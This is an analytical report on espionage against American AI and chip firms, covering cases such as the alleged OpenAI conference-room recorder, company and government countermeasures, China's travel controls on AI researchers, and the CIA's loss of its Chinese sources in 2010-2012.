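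China has arrested people too. In December 2023 it detained a South Korean engineer who had worked for Samsung and then for CXMT, on suspicion of passing chip information to South Korea. CXMT, the buyer in the South Korean case, was the supposed victim in this one. China tries espionage cases behind closed doors, so outsiders can't check the evidence against him as they can with Ding. Chinese courts also try cases of commercial theft between Chinese companies. In 2025 a Shanghai court reportedly convicted 14 people of taking chip secrets from Huawei to a start-up.

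### Who ends up in court

Nearly all these defendants took designs or production methods that a business could use. Some American cases involve no foreign buyer. Donald Olgado took several thousand files from the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials, and the government said he wanted to copy one of the firm's products for an unauthorised spin-off company. A jury found him guilty on all 11 counts, according to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Donald Olgado*. None of the cases involves an agent who reported on a laboratory's intentions, the strength of its unreleased models or its safety tests.

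These cases don't show that nobody spies on those things, because courts see only people who were caught and whom a government decided to charge. Commercial thieves are much more likely to be both caught and charged. They have to show their new employer or investors what they know, as Ding did from a stage, while an insider who talks to a case officer twice a year may never copy a file.

An invented example shows how much this could distort the record. Suppose an industry has ten commercial thieves and two state agents, and 30% of the thieves but only 5% of the agents end up in court. On average, 3 thieves and 0.1 agents would appear in court, a ratio of 30 to 1, when the true ratio is 5 to 1.

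Some cases never reach prosecutors because companies do not report them. OpenAI, for example, did not tell the FBI about the hacker who read its internal forum in 2023. A trial can also embarrass the victim. Google had to explain in open court how an engineer had moved 14,000 pages past its security staff, and it recovered less than $190,000.

Governments then choose which of the cases they hear about to prosecute. In the United States, only the head of the Justice Department's national security division can approve a charge under section 1831. Under *Economic Espionage*, a chapter of the department's manual, prosecutors should consider evidence of a foreign government's involvement, the harm to the owner, the type of secret, whether a civil lawsuit would be enough, and how far a prosecution would deter others. An intelligence agency may prefer to avoid a trial so that it can keep watching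 a spy, feed him false information or protect the source who exposed him.

The number of China cases in the record also depends on political priorities, and a campaign against Chinese spying raises it whether or not there is more spying. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran such a campaign, the China Initiative, which targeted Chinese economic espionage but also led to charges against academics who had allegedly concealed ties to China. A judge acquitted one of them, Anming Hu, in 2021, finding no adequate evidence that he had knowingly broken NASA's disclosure rules, AIP reported.

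In February 2023 the departments of Justice and Commerce set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to stop adversaries from illegally acquiring sensitive technology. It brought 14 cases in its first year, many of them involving smuggled goods. The government has since reportedly disbanded it. If the number of cases now falls, it may be because fewer prosecutors are looking for them.

Even when a theft appears linked to a foreign state, prosecutors may settle for the lesser charge of trade-secret theft. Peter Williams, an Australian who worked for an American defence contractor, stole eight of its tools for breaking into computers. The State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) links the theft to a Russian broker that openly advertises the Russian government as a customer. Williams pleaded guilty in 2025 to theft of trade secrets, so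 a count of Russian espionage cases based on convictions under section 1831 would omit his.

The definition of a trade secret excludes still more cases. A timetable for a training run probably qualifies, since competitors would pay for it. The fact that managers had cut a safety test from six weeks to nine days has little commercial value, so an insider who tells a foreign officer about it is much less clearly stealing a trade secret. Prosecutors could instead charge the insider with acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, but they would have to prove that the insider had agreed to work under that government's direction or control. They again could not convict an informant who thought he was chatting to a consultant.

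## How far American AI companies can guard against spies

A company can act on much less evidence than a prosecutor needs. It can change a lock, dismiss an engineer or warn staff about a stranger without proving who sent the stranger. American AI companies had several reasons to take such precautions in 2026. In the best-known incidents, the suspected spies could have gathered information from conversations, a method that seldom appears in the court cases.

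### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026 a hidden audio recorder came to light at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Somebody had concealed it in toilet paper behind a television, as Lacsina reported in *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and for briefings with government officials and business partners. Footage from 5 October allegedly shows Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, checking the device. The FBI arrested him four days later, and OpenAI fired him. Prosecutors say that he had joined in July 2025 and had no authority to enter the room, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*

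Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications. Prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government, but they have described close ties to one. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) summarises their memo asking the court to keep him in jail. The memo alleges that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and asked when he would leave OpenAI. Alfozan replied that he would stay until his stock vested. He had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, officially for parental leave. After the arrest, his wife left on another flight, which prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked and paid for.

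Most of this is evidence that Alfozan planned to move to Saudi Arabia, which is legal. Some of it counts against the idea that he was a recruited insider, because a case officer with a source at OpenAI would normally want him to stay there, and the royal was urging him to leave. The recorder and the hundreds of audio files investigators found on his computer are harder to explain innocently. Prosecutors say they are still investigating what he meant to do with the files.

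Alex Tse, a magistrate judge in San Francisco, allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. Tse cited insufficient evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" of trade-secret theft or of work as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that this wrongly presumed their investigation was over, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) reports. The next day they asked the court to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) gives 3 December as the hearing date.

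OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. A rival's intelligence service might have preferred the recordings to any of these. Leaders decide in such a room whether to start a training run, delay a release or overrule the safety staff, and some of them would never put their reasons in writing. A listener would hear the decision weeks or months before its effects were visible outside the company, and would also hear what the company told American officials about its models. He wouldn't learn how to build a model, because executives rarely discuss training methods in usable detail.

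### Jensen Huang and Alice Huang

The New York Times reported in November that Beijing had recruited Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen, to collect intelligence on Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. It reported that the two, who are not related, had an affair. She was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips since June 2024, according to *Who is Alice Huang?* (Cole, 2026). The Commerce Department had already been investigating whether Megaspeed was helping China smuggle restricted chips. The Times also reported that President Trump received a briefing on the relationship about a year earlier and took no action. The intelligence behind the allegation is not public.

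Jensen Huang has admitted the affair but says he does not believe she was a spy. China's foreign ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". Huang resigned in mid-November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Trump then said the attorney general had confirmed there was no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). Nvidia said its board was confident, based on input from senior levels of the government, that his return posed no national security risk. A committee of independent directors is still investigating.

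These statements could all be true even if the allegation is too. Huang may have broken no law and suspected nothing.

Congress heard three days of testimony at the start of December. House members questioned Jensen Huang in private for nearly 12 hours on the 1st and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, for nine hours on the 2nd. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told reporters that Teter had "absolutely" contradicted Huang, but said he believed Teter had not known about the affair. Gregory Meeks, a Democratic member, said Teter had testified that Alice Huang asked Jensen Huang for a job in government relations at Nvidia. *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026) reports both men's remarks, which outsiders cannot check against the private testimony.

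On 3 December Huang testified in public, under oath, to the Senate Banking Committee. He said he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that he had no evidence Alice Huang was a spy involved in it. He holds a security clearance but had not reported the relationship to the government, because his lawyers advised him that he did not have to. When Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked about the phone and laptop that Alice Huang had had access to, he said he had returned them to the company and would "love to cooperate" with a forensic examination, according to AP's *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026).

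Nobody has shown that she learned anything of value from Huang. She could have learned a lot, even though Nvidia is not a frontier laboratory. Its largest customers order chips far ahead, so Huang can tell roughly how much computing power several laboratories will add in the next year or two, whereas a spy inside one laboratory would know only about that one. Huang also talks regularly to Trump, and might have repeated what the president thought about selling chips to China. He would be a poor source on what an unreleased model can do or how carefully its developer tests it. Copying his phone and laptop could be more useful than talking to him, because it would not require asking questions that might make him suspicious.

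### The woman at the gym

Approaches to ordinary staff rarely become public, but the New York Times reported one on 2 December in an investigation based on court records and more than 20 interviews. An engineer in Google's AI division told the paper that a woman had approached him at a gym in New York earlier in the year. She said she came from a small Californian town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He thought something "felt off" and reported her. Google's security team later told him that she was most likely a spy, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), which summarises the investigation.

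A second person confirmed the engineer's account, but this supports only his description of what happened to him. The security team's reasons for its conclusion are not public. The woman may have worked for a competitor, since the Times lists corporate rivals among those who target AI companies, along with China, Russia and Gulf states.

A spy who befriended an engineer would probably learn little over one lunch, but over several months could learn which team was working late, whether the new model had impressed its own engineers, and who was unhappy enough to be worth approaching next. The engineer would see no sign of theft, because the spy would have taken nothing from his computer.

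Even a list of such people is useful to an intelligence service. In November US prosecutors announced the indictment of a Russian man for allegedly watching employees of a Silicon Valley defence company and collecting information about them (Quinn, 2026, *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm*).

### How common the approaches are

A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which a spy uses romance or sex to get close to a target, had nearly doubled in a year. The team member gave no starting number, so the increase could be only about five cases. Some of it may also reflect more reporting, because Google advised its staff about strangers that year and people report more strangers after reading such advice.

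The nearest official figures come from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees security at companies that do classified work. For fiscal 2025 it identified roughly 2,900 incidents of foreign entities seeking sensitive information or technology, up from more than 2,700 in its previous report. The agency identifies these incidents from suspicious contacts that companies report, and the number of those reports fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000 over the same period. Foreign services may have become more active, contractors may have stopped sending in trivial reports, or the agency may have begun to sort reports differently.

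The DCSA's figures cover cleared defence contractors and universities. They do not measure how often spies approach AI companies in particular, and many people at a frontier laboratory do no classified work. The figures also do not measure how many approaches succeed. Successful elicitation tends to go unreported, because the engineer remembers it as an ordinary social conversation.

The number of investigations is another imperfect measure. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, said in 2022 that the bureau was opening a new counterintelligence case related to China about every 12 hours. Many cases end without a charge, and most had nothing to do with AI.

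Former FBI officials told Dorfman and Cadell (*China's spies have long been rampant in Silicon Valley*, 2026) that companies and officials have sometimes played down suspected espionage for fear of hurting the business.

### Locks, logs and advice about hotel bars

Vetting before hiring can expose a false CV, heavy debts or an undisclosed second employer. Alfozan had studied at MIT and Berkeley and worked at Meta, according to his LinkedIn profile, and an ordinary background check might have found nothing wrong. An employer can't read a candidate's private WhatsApp messages or search a government's files on foreign intelligence officers. A check at hiring also misses anyone who turns later, as the Google engineer Linwei Ding did. The government checks people with security clearances repeatedly, but Huang's testimony shows that even that system depends heavily on what they choose to report.

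Limits on access work only if the company enforces them physically. If prosecutors are right, OpenAI had a rule barring Alfozan from the executives' conference room, but he went in anyway. A badge reader on the door might have stopped him or recorded his visits, but it wouldn't stop an executive from repeating the discussion to a friend.

Monitoring software works best against people who move files, although at Google the logs exposed Ding only after a tip from outside. It cannot detect a conversation or a recorder hidden behind a television. People have to search the room by hand to find a recorder that only stores sound, because it sends out no radio signal to detect. Daily searches would be expensive if they covered every meeting room, but not if they were limited to the few where executives make major decisions.

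Advice to staff is the cheapest defence. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google issued guidance that included avoiding strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars. This would not have covered a gym, but the Google engineer reported the woman anyway, so a general habit of reporting is probably more useful than a list of dangerous places. Some companies also discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad. This seems a poor idea, since Jensen Huang was married. It would probably also be illegal in California, where employment law forbids discrimination by sex or marital status.

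The FBI can warn a company that a particular recruiter or investor works for an intelligence service, which the company cannot find out for itself. The bureau can do this only if it has identified the person, and it may withhold the warning to protect its source.

Chief executives are a special problem because they have the widest access and nobody below them wants to ask about their private lives. After the affair became public, Huang arranged for Nvidia's chief security officer to report directly to him. That should get security problems to the top faster, except when they involve Huang himself. The board's new National Security and Export Control Committee could investigate such a case without going through him, because all its members are independent directors.

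### What Washington offers

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum mainly about speeding up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Under the memorandum, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence are also to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*. Agencies are to help willing companies protect their technology, including by vetting personnel.

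Government help could fill the largest gap in private vetting, since agencies can check a candidate's contacts against intelligence that employers may not see. But the memorandum binds only agencies, so companies can decline the help. Some employees, particularly those with family in China, will also dislike their employer sending their names to the FBI.

This help depends on having enough staff to give it. Reports that FBI counterintelligence squads are short of agents are disputed. Figures that Senator Mark Warner released in October 2025 showed nearly a quarter of all FBI agents working on immigration enforcement, but not how many had come from counterintelligence. A White House official told the Times that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology, but that does not establish whether the squads have enough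 agents. The administration had reportedly disbanded the Justice Department's Disruptive Technology Strike Force, but on 5 November the department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to guard against misuse of advanced AI by foreign states and criminals.

The FBI arrested Alfozan nine days after the recorder came to light, so it can evidently move quickly when a company brings it a suspect and a device. Finding a spy whom nobody has reported takes far more agents, because they have to watch many people who turn out to be innocent. A shortage of agents would probably affect these searches first, and outsiders would see only fewer cases.

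### Foreign-born researchers

A laboratory that refused to hire anyone with ties to a rival country would lose much of its staff. MacroPolo, a research group, traced the backgrounds of researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. It found that 38% of the top researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers from selecting people by national origin. Under the Immigration and Nationality Act, they also generally may not prefer citizens to permanent residents or refugees unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A company may refuse to sponsor work visas, but that would exclude Canadian applicants as well as Chinese ones. Jobs that require a security clearance are an exception, but most jobs at a frontier laboratory do not require one.

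Nationality might still help a security team identify spies. If a laboratory has 5,000 employees, five of them spies, a screening method that flags 80% of spies and 2% of everyone else would flag four spies and about 100 innocent people. If 1,000 of those employees come from the rival country and all five spies are among them, screening only that group would still flag four spies but only about 20 innocent people. A flagged person would then be a spy one time in six instead of one time in 26.

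That is a real gain, but it depends on every spy coming from the rival country. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer convicted in 2018 of spying for China, was an American with no Chinese ancestry. Once a rival's intelligence service learns that a company watches only one group, it can recruit from the others. Colleagues would also notice that all 20 innocent suspects came from the same group.

In 2021, MIT Technology Review examined 77 cases from the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge of economic espionage or trade-secret theft. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, and nearly 90% were of Chinese heritage. The conviction rate was low partly because some defendants were overseas and out of reach and some cases were still in progress. But prosecutors also dropped several cases against academics,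 including the one against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2022.

Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 faculty members of Chinese descent at American universities around the end of the initiative. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), they reported that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, and some who thought about leaving may not go. Industrial researchers may feel differently, since few of them depend on federal grants. Even figures half as large would matter to any employer that competes with Chinese laboratories for staff.

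The United States has lost a leading scientist to China through suspicion before. It revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at Caltech, in 1950 and allowed him to leave for China five years later. He went on to lead China's missile programme.

Security officials reply that the threat is real, even if some prosecutions were flawed. Bill Essayli, a federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, called Chinese espionage "extremely pervasive" in October and said his office had charged several alleged Chinese spies in recent months, according to *DOJ prosecutor says Chinese espionage is 'extremely pervasive' in US* (2026). William Hannas of Georgetown University told Winton and Jarvie (2026), in *China's spy network in the Golden State*, that Silicon Valley gives China access to innovations at their earliest stages. When the Justice Department ended the China Initiative, Matthew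 Olsen, who ran its national security division, acknowledged that the perception of bias was harmful but said he had not found that bias drove the cases.

The Chinese state was clearly involved in the case of Xu Yanjun, an officer of its Ministry of State Security (MSS). Xu arranged for an engineer from GE Aviation, which makes jet engines, to lecture at a university in Nanjing in 2017, and then began asking him for technical information. When the FBI confronted the engineer, who was himself from China, he agreed to help. He kept corresponding with Xu until Xu travelled to Belgium to meet him, and police arrested Xu there. A jury convicted Xu of economic espionage in 2021. Security services could lose this kind of help if people from China came under indiscriminate suspicion.

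Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that risk-based vetting would let American laboratories protect national security while still recruiting the best researchers from abroad. A laboratory could start with the job, checking everyone who can access the model weights or attend meetings where key decisions are made, wherever they were born, and asking all of them about undisclosed employers, foreign payments and pressure on relatives. Such checks would flag fewer people for their origins alone, but they would still fall more heavily on some groups, since a researcher with parents in Shanghai would have more questions to answer about relatives than one with parents in Ohio.

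How the company treats those answers will affect what employees report later. The Google engineer lost nothing by reporting the woman at the gym, but a Chinese-born colleague who received the same invitation to lunch would have to wonder whether the security team would thank him for reporting it or open a file on him.

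## China's limits on travel and foreign contact by AI researchers

The Chinese government can forbid researchers to leave the country, a power American laboratories don't have over their engineers. Since early 2025, the government has reportedly gone from advising leading AI researchers not to visit the United States to deciding whether some of them may go abroad at all. Only some of these measures appear in published law. The evidence for the rest, including the strictest, comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

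### From advice to permission

In March 2025 Beijing reportedly advised AI executives against travelling to the United States. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* attributes the advice to fears of data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff. That month The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

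The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports, citing Bloomberg, that other private companies have since asked top researchers for their passports too. This claim is doubtful, because Bloomberg's text, reproduced in ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), mentions employers holding passports only at state-owned enterprises.

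Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that government agencies had begun to require approval for foreign trips by selected people at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) attributes this to people familiar with the matter. Some engineers at private companies already had to report their trips to the authorities, but did not necessarily need permission. The new list includes founders, researchers and executives. Officials reportedly choose them more for their individual importance to the country than for their rank or employer. Bloomberg's sources did not say how many people are on the list or which office approves their trips.

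On 28 September Bloomberg reported that some AI and chip executives also needed approval for their spouses and children to go abroad, even briefly. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk notes that this is not a blanket ban and that nobody outside the government knows whether it covers every listed person's family. Beijing reportedly plans to add more names to the list.

| Date | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
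| March 2025 | Advice to leading AI figures not to visit the United States | Anonymous sources |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek's parent holds some employees' passports | Anonymous sources |
| May 2026 | Selected people at private AI companies need approval to go abroad | Anonymous sources |
| 15 September 2026 | Ministries may bar people who break technology-export rules from leaving China | Published regulation |
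| 28 September 2026 | Some executives' spouses and children need approval too | Anonymous sources |

Dozens of articles in several languages describe the 2026 approval rules, but most repeat Bloomberg's two reports without confirming them. An exception is *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026), for which the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報) interviewed an executive at a well-known Chinese AI-chip company. He said that he and other staff with access to secrets had been under exit restrictions for several years and needed strict approval even to visit Hong Kong. His spouse and children could still travel, and the children could apply to study abroad. His account is also anonymous, but it supports the claim that the controls extend to private companies. It also suggests that the controls began earlier than Bloomberg's reports imply, and that the family rule was far from universal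 at the end of September.

### What the September regulation says

The only measure with a public text is a State Council regulation on leaving and entering the country. Mok's *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit* (2026) dates it to 22 July. The government announced it on 31 July, and it took effect on 15 September. The official summary, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), focuses on safety warnings for tourists and does not mention technology.

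The provision that matters to AI researchers is one sentence in Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), translated by Sinocism. It lets the commerce ministry and other State Council departments bar citizens from leaving China if they break the rules on export control or on the import and export of technology in ways that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The article sets no time limit on these bans, whereas a citizen who commits crimes abroad that endanger national security faces a ban of six months to three years from the date of return.

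Article 6 requires the deciding authority to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the ban and how to appeal it. The authority may withhold this notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Officials could easily invoke that exception in a case about frontier AI, and a researcher might first learn of the ban at the airport.

Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, think the regulation creates no new approval system and doesn't let the authorities bar someone just for having a certain job or employer. But they advise companies to ask whether remote access, a portable device or a spoken conversation could count as sending controlled technology abroad. If so, a researcher who explained controlled technology in a conversation abroad might have committed the violation that Article 4 requires.

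The approval rule that Bloomberg described goes well beyond this. It applies to people who have broken no rule, and the sentence in Article 4 does not mention relatives. No published document has set out a penalty for a listed researcher who travels without asking. Song and Guan write that when public officials fail to get an employer's approval, it is generally an internal disciplinary matter. Border officers enforce a ban only when a competent authority has formally imposed one. Even without a formal ban, though, a researcher whose employer holds his passport cannot readily travel abroad.

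Chong Ja Ian, of the National University of Singapore, thinks the regulation's categories are vague enough for officials to adjust. He told AFP that outsiders will learn how China applies them only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

### Nuclear scientists, state executives and the Counter-Espionage Law

For years, Beijing has restricted travel by nuclear scientists, leading university researchers and executives of state firms. State-owned enterprises commonly keep their senior executives' passports. Under the State Secrets Law, last revised in February 2024, people whose posts give them access to classified information need approval to leave the country. Sing Tao Daily uses that law's term for such people to describe the chip executive's colleagues, so the old rules may have covered their company because it held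 state secrets. If Bloomberg's sources are right, its list is different because it can include engineers who have never seen a classified document.

Officials could draw up such a list under existing law. The National People's Congress' *Exit-Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012) lets departments of the State Council stop a citizen from leaving the country if that person might endanger national security or interests, even if they have broken no rule. Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group, warned in April 2023 that China's exit bans were growing in scope and number.

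China adopted its Counter-Espionage Law in November 2014, and a revised version took effect in July 2023. The revision gives the state security authorities their own power to stop citizens from leaving the country if they might endanger national security or seriously damage national interests once abroad. That power fits the reported list better than the 2026 regulation does, because it concerns what a person might do later. No public evidence shows which law, if any, the authorities are using. They may simply be making requests, which few founders would defy.

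The 2023 revision also widened the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to cover other documents, data and materials related to national security and interests. That could include an unreleased model's test scores, even unclassified ones. Unlike the American definition of a trade secret, the Chinese definition of espionage doesn't depend on commercial value, so telling a foreigner that managers cut a safety test short is much riskier in China.

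### Meta's attempt to buy Manus

Manus, a company that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves), started in China and later moved to Singapore. In December 2025 the American company Meta set out to buy it for about $2 billion. China's main economic planning agency blocked the deal on national security grounds in April 2026, and Meta has since begun to separate the two companies' operations and data.

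Officials barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China while investigating the purchase, according to the Financial Times. The company had moved to Singapore, but that didn't stop Beijing from restricting their travel. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls, dates reports of a ban on the chief executive to March. It thinks the new Article 4 gives such bans a clear legal basis, which they evidently lacked before.

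The advice against American travel and the first reports about DeepSeek's passports came about nine months before Meta's bid for Manus, so the bid can't have prompted the first controls. It may be why they spread, though Bloomberg's sources said in May that the approval rule was not necessarily linked to the deal, and Newtalk found no evidence in September that the deal had led directly to the family rule.

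### Technology, talent and foreign recruiters

Stopping technology transfer is the best-supported of the possible motives. It appears in the text of Article 4. In a question-and-answer document that Webull reposted, officials also explained the regulation partly by pointing to citizens who illegally transfer technology after leaving the country. Asia Times (2026) also reads the rules as an attempt to stop experienced engineers from leaking know-how. A travel ban serves that purpose only for know-how that engineers carry in their heads, because they can send files from Hangzhou as easily as from San Francisco.

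The evidence that Beijing wants to keep talent is more indirect. Poaching was among the fears behind the 2025 advice, and the sale of Manus would have put a Chinese-founded team under an American owner. The family rule also fits this aim, because a researcher at a conference is less likely to stay abroad if his children are in Beijing. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) mentions unattributed speculation that the rule is meant to stop whole families from fleeing. If retention is the aim, the approval rule has an obvious gap, since it leaves out engineers not important enough to list. Bloomberg warned that ambitious engineers may now decide to go abroad earlier in their careers.

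No official in any of these reports cites recruitment by foreign intelligence services as a reason for the rules, but some circumstantial evidence supports it. The rules resemble those for nuclear scientists, whom foreign services have always wanted to meet, and they apply to short trips. A government that feared only emigration could let a researcher spend three days in Singapore while his family stayed at home. A case officer, though, may need only one evening with him. A competitor's engineer might also need only one evening, so the rule on short trips fits a fear of technology leaks just as well.

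Knowing which agency approves the trips would help explain the purpose of the restrictions. If it is the Ministry of State Security, counterintelligence is probably a large part of the purpose, whereas the industry ministry would care more about technology. Bloomberg asked the industry ministry for comment and got no answer, but that does little to show that the ministry is in charge.

### What foreign observers lose

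The travel limits deprive foreign intelligence services of their safest places to meet researchers. Meeting in a Singapore hotel was much easier than meeting inside China, where a foreign service has to contend with cameras and with the security services that destroyed a CIA network between 2010 and 2012. The controls also make defection harder. When only the researcher needed permission to travel, the family could leave first on an ordinary holiday and the researcher could join them from his next conference. The family rule prevents this for anyone it covers.

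The few researchers who still travel will be harder to trust, because the authorities have approved their trips. To use invented numbers, suppose that ten genuine volunteers and two double agents would have approached a Western embassy without the controls. If the controls keep eight of the genuine volunteers at home but neither of the double agents, the proportion of double agents rises from one in six to one in two. Any system that lets out only people the state trusts will raise that proportion.

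Scientists who have nothing to do with spying also lose informal contact with foreign colleagues. An evaluator from London might once have asked a colleague from Hangzhou over coffee how long a laboratory's safety tests had lasted. Official talks are a poor substitute. According to Sing Tao Daily, the American treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier, neither of whom runs safety tests, held their governments' first formal discussion of AI in New York on 20 September.

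None of the reported measures restricts papers or published model weights, so anyone can still download an open Chinese model and measure what it can do. Outsiders will therefore continue to get good evidence about the capabilities of the models Chinese companies release, but less evidence about how carefully those companies handle their next ones. A nervous government that sees each new model but never meets the people who argued for delaying it may wrongly conclude that nobody at the company wanted a delay.

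Travel limits do not prevent an insider in China from copying documents or an intruder abroad from entering a network. An intelligence service that can no longer meet researchers at conferences will probably put more of its effort into these methods, which are more alarming to discover than a conversation at a conference.

### Resentment and the value of the list

The controls might also create the disloyalty they are meant to prevent. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, argued in May that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* also suggests that the curbs could backfire. Both were discussing retention, but intelligence recruiters look for grievances, and an engineer who needs official permission for a family holiday in Japan has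 one for as long as the rule lasts.

A foreign intelligence service can exploit a researcher's grievance only if it can reach the researcher. If the restrictions doubled the number of researchers willing to talk but cut the chance of safely contacting each one by three-quarters, the service would have half as many sources. Nobody has published figures for either effect. Most people who resent a travel rule never consider espionage, especially in a country that can punish it with death. Foreign governments are more likely to benefit slowly, through young engineers who leave early to avoid the list. These engineers will know few secrets when they arrive, but some of their former classmates will be running Chinese laboratories in ten years.

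Western governments learned from Vetrov's documents which technologies the Soviet Union lacked, and from this list they would learn which people Chinese officials consider too important to lose. A foreign service might guess some of the names without stealing the list, by noting who has stopped coming to conferences. In a hypothetical case, 5,000 Chinese researchers usually attend, and 100 of them are on the list and now stay at home. If 10% of the others also miss a given year for ordinary reasons, there are 590 absentees, and about one in six is on the list. If the others each have a 10% chance of missing the next year, regardless of whether they missed the first, about 149 people will miss both years, and two-thirds of them will be on the list.

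Real absences are less random than that. An American visa refusal can keep the same unlisted person away for years, and a listed person may get permission to go. Beijing could also hide its most important researchers by restricting many less important ones. Its reported plan to add names to the list might have that effect, though it would also give more people a reason to resent the rules.

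## How the CIA lost its sources in China, 2010 to 2012

The CIA's experience in China is relevant to any foreign service that wants sources inside the country's laboratories. The agency spent years building a network of sources in the Chinese government, and Chinese counterintelligence destroyed it in about two years.

The New York Times first reported the losses in May 2017, citing ten current and former American officials. According to DW's summary of that report, *China 'killed CIA sources, crippled spying'* (2017), the CIA was getting high-quality information about the Chinese government until 2010, when the supply began to dwindle. By early 2011 sources were disappearing. Three officials said that the authorities shot one man in front of his colleagues in the courtyard of a government building, according to Axios' *China killed or imprisoned CIA sources to stop US spying* (2017).

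The Times reported that at least a dozen sources were killed, and that 18 to 20 were killed or imprisoned. Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) cited former officials who put the number executed at around 30, a count that included people close to the sources. These officials also said that China eventually killed every source it detained, whereas the Times reported that some were imprisoned. In November 2018, Yahoo News reported more than two dozen deaths. In May 2025, the Washington Post, in an article republished by Stars and Stripes (2025), reported that as many as two dozen sources were executed or imprisoned. All these counts come from Americans, most of them unnamed, who may have known different parts of the case. A cautious estimate is that the CIA lost roughly 20 sources, of whom at least a dozen were killed.

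The CIA and the FBI set up a joint task force, which investigated almost every employee of the US embassy in Beijing. It identified three possible causes: a traitor, careless work by case officers, and a breach of the system sources used to send messages. One former official told Foreign Policy that the task force blamed a "confluence and combination of events". By 2013 the two agencies had concluded that China could no longer identify American agents, but in 2017 investigators still disagreed about how it had identified them in the first place.

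### The case against Jerry Lee

The suspected traitor was Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former case officer who left the CIA in 2007 and settled in Hong Kong. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Espionage*, the FBI learned that two Chinese intelligence officers offered him $100,000 in cash in April 2010 and promised to take care of him "for life". In May they began sending him requests for information, mostly about the CIA, and he made the first of a series of cash deposits that reached hundreds of thousands of dollars. He also wrote a document describing where the CIA would post certain officers and the place and time of a sensitive operation.

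The FBI searched his hotel room in Honolulu in August 2012. Agents found the document, which he had deleted, on a thumb drive. They also found notebooks, mostly about his work before 2004, that contained the true names of CIA sources and the places where he had met them.

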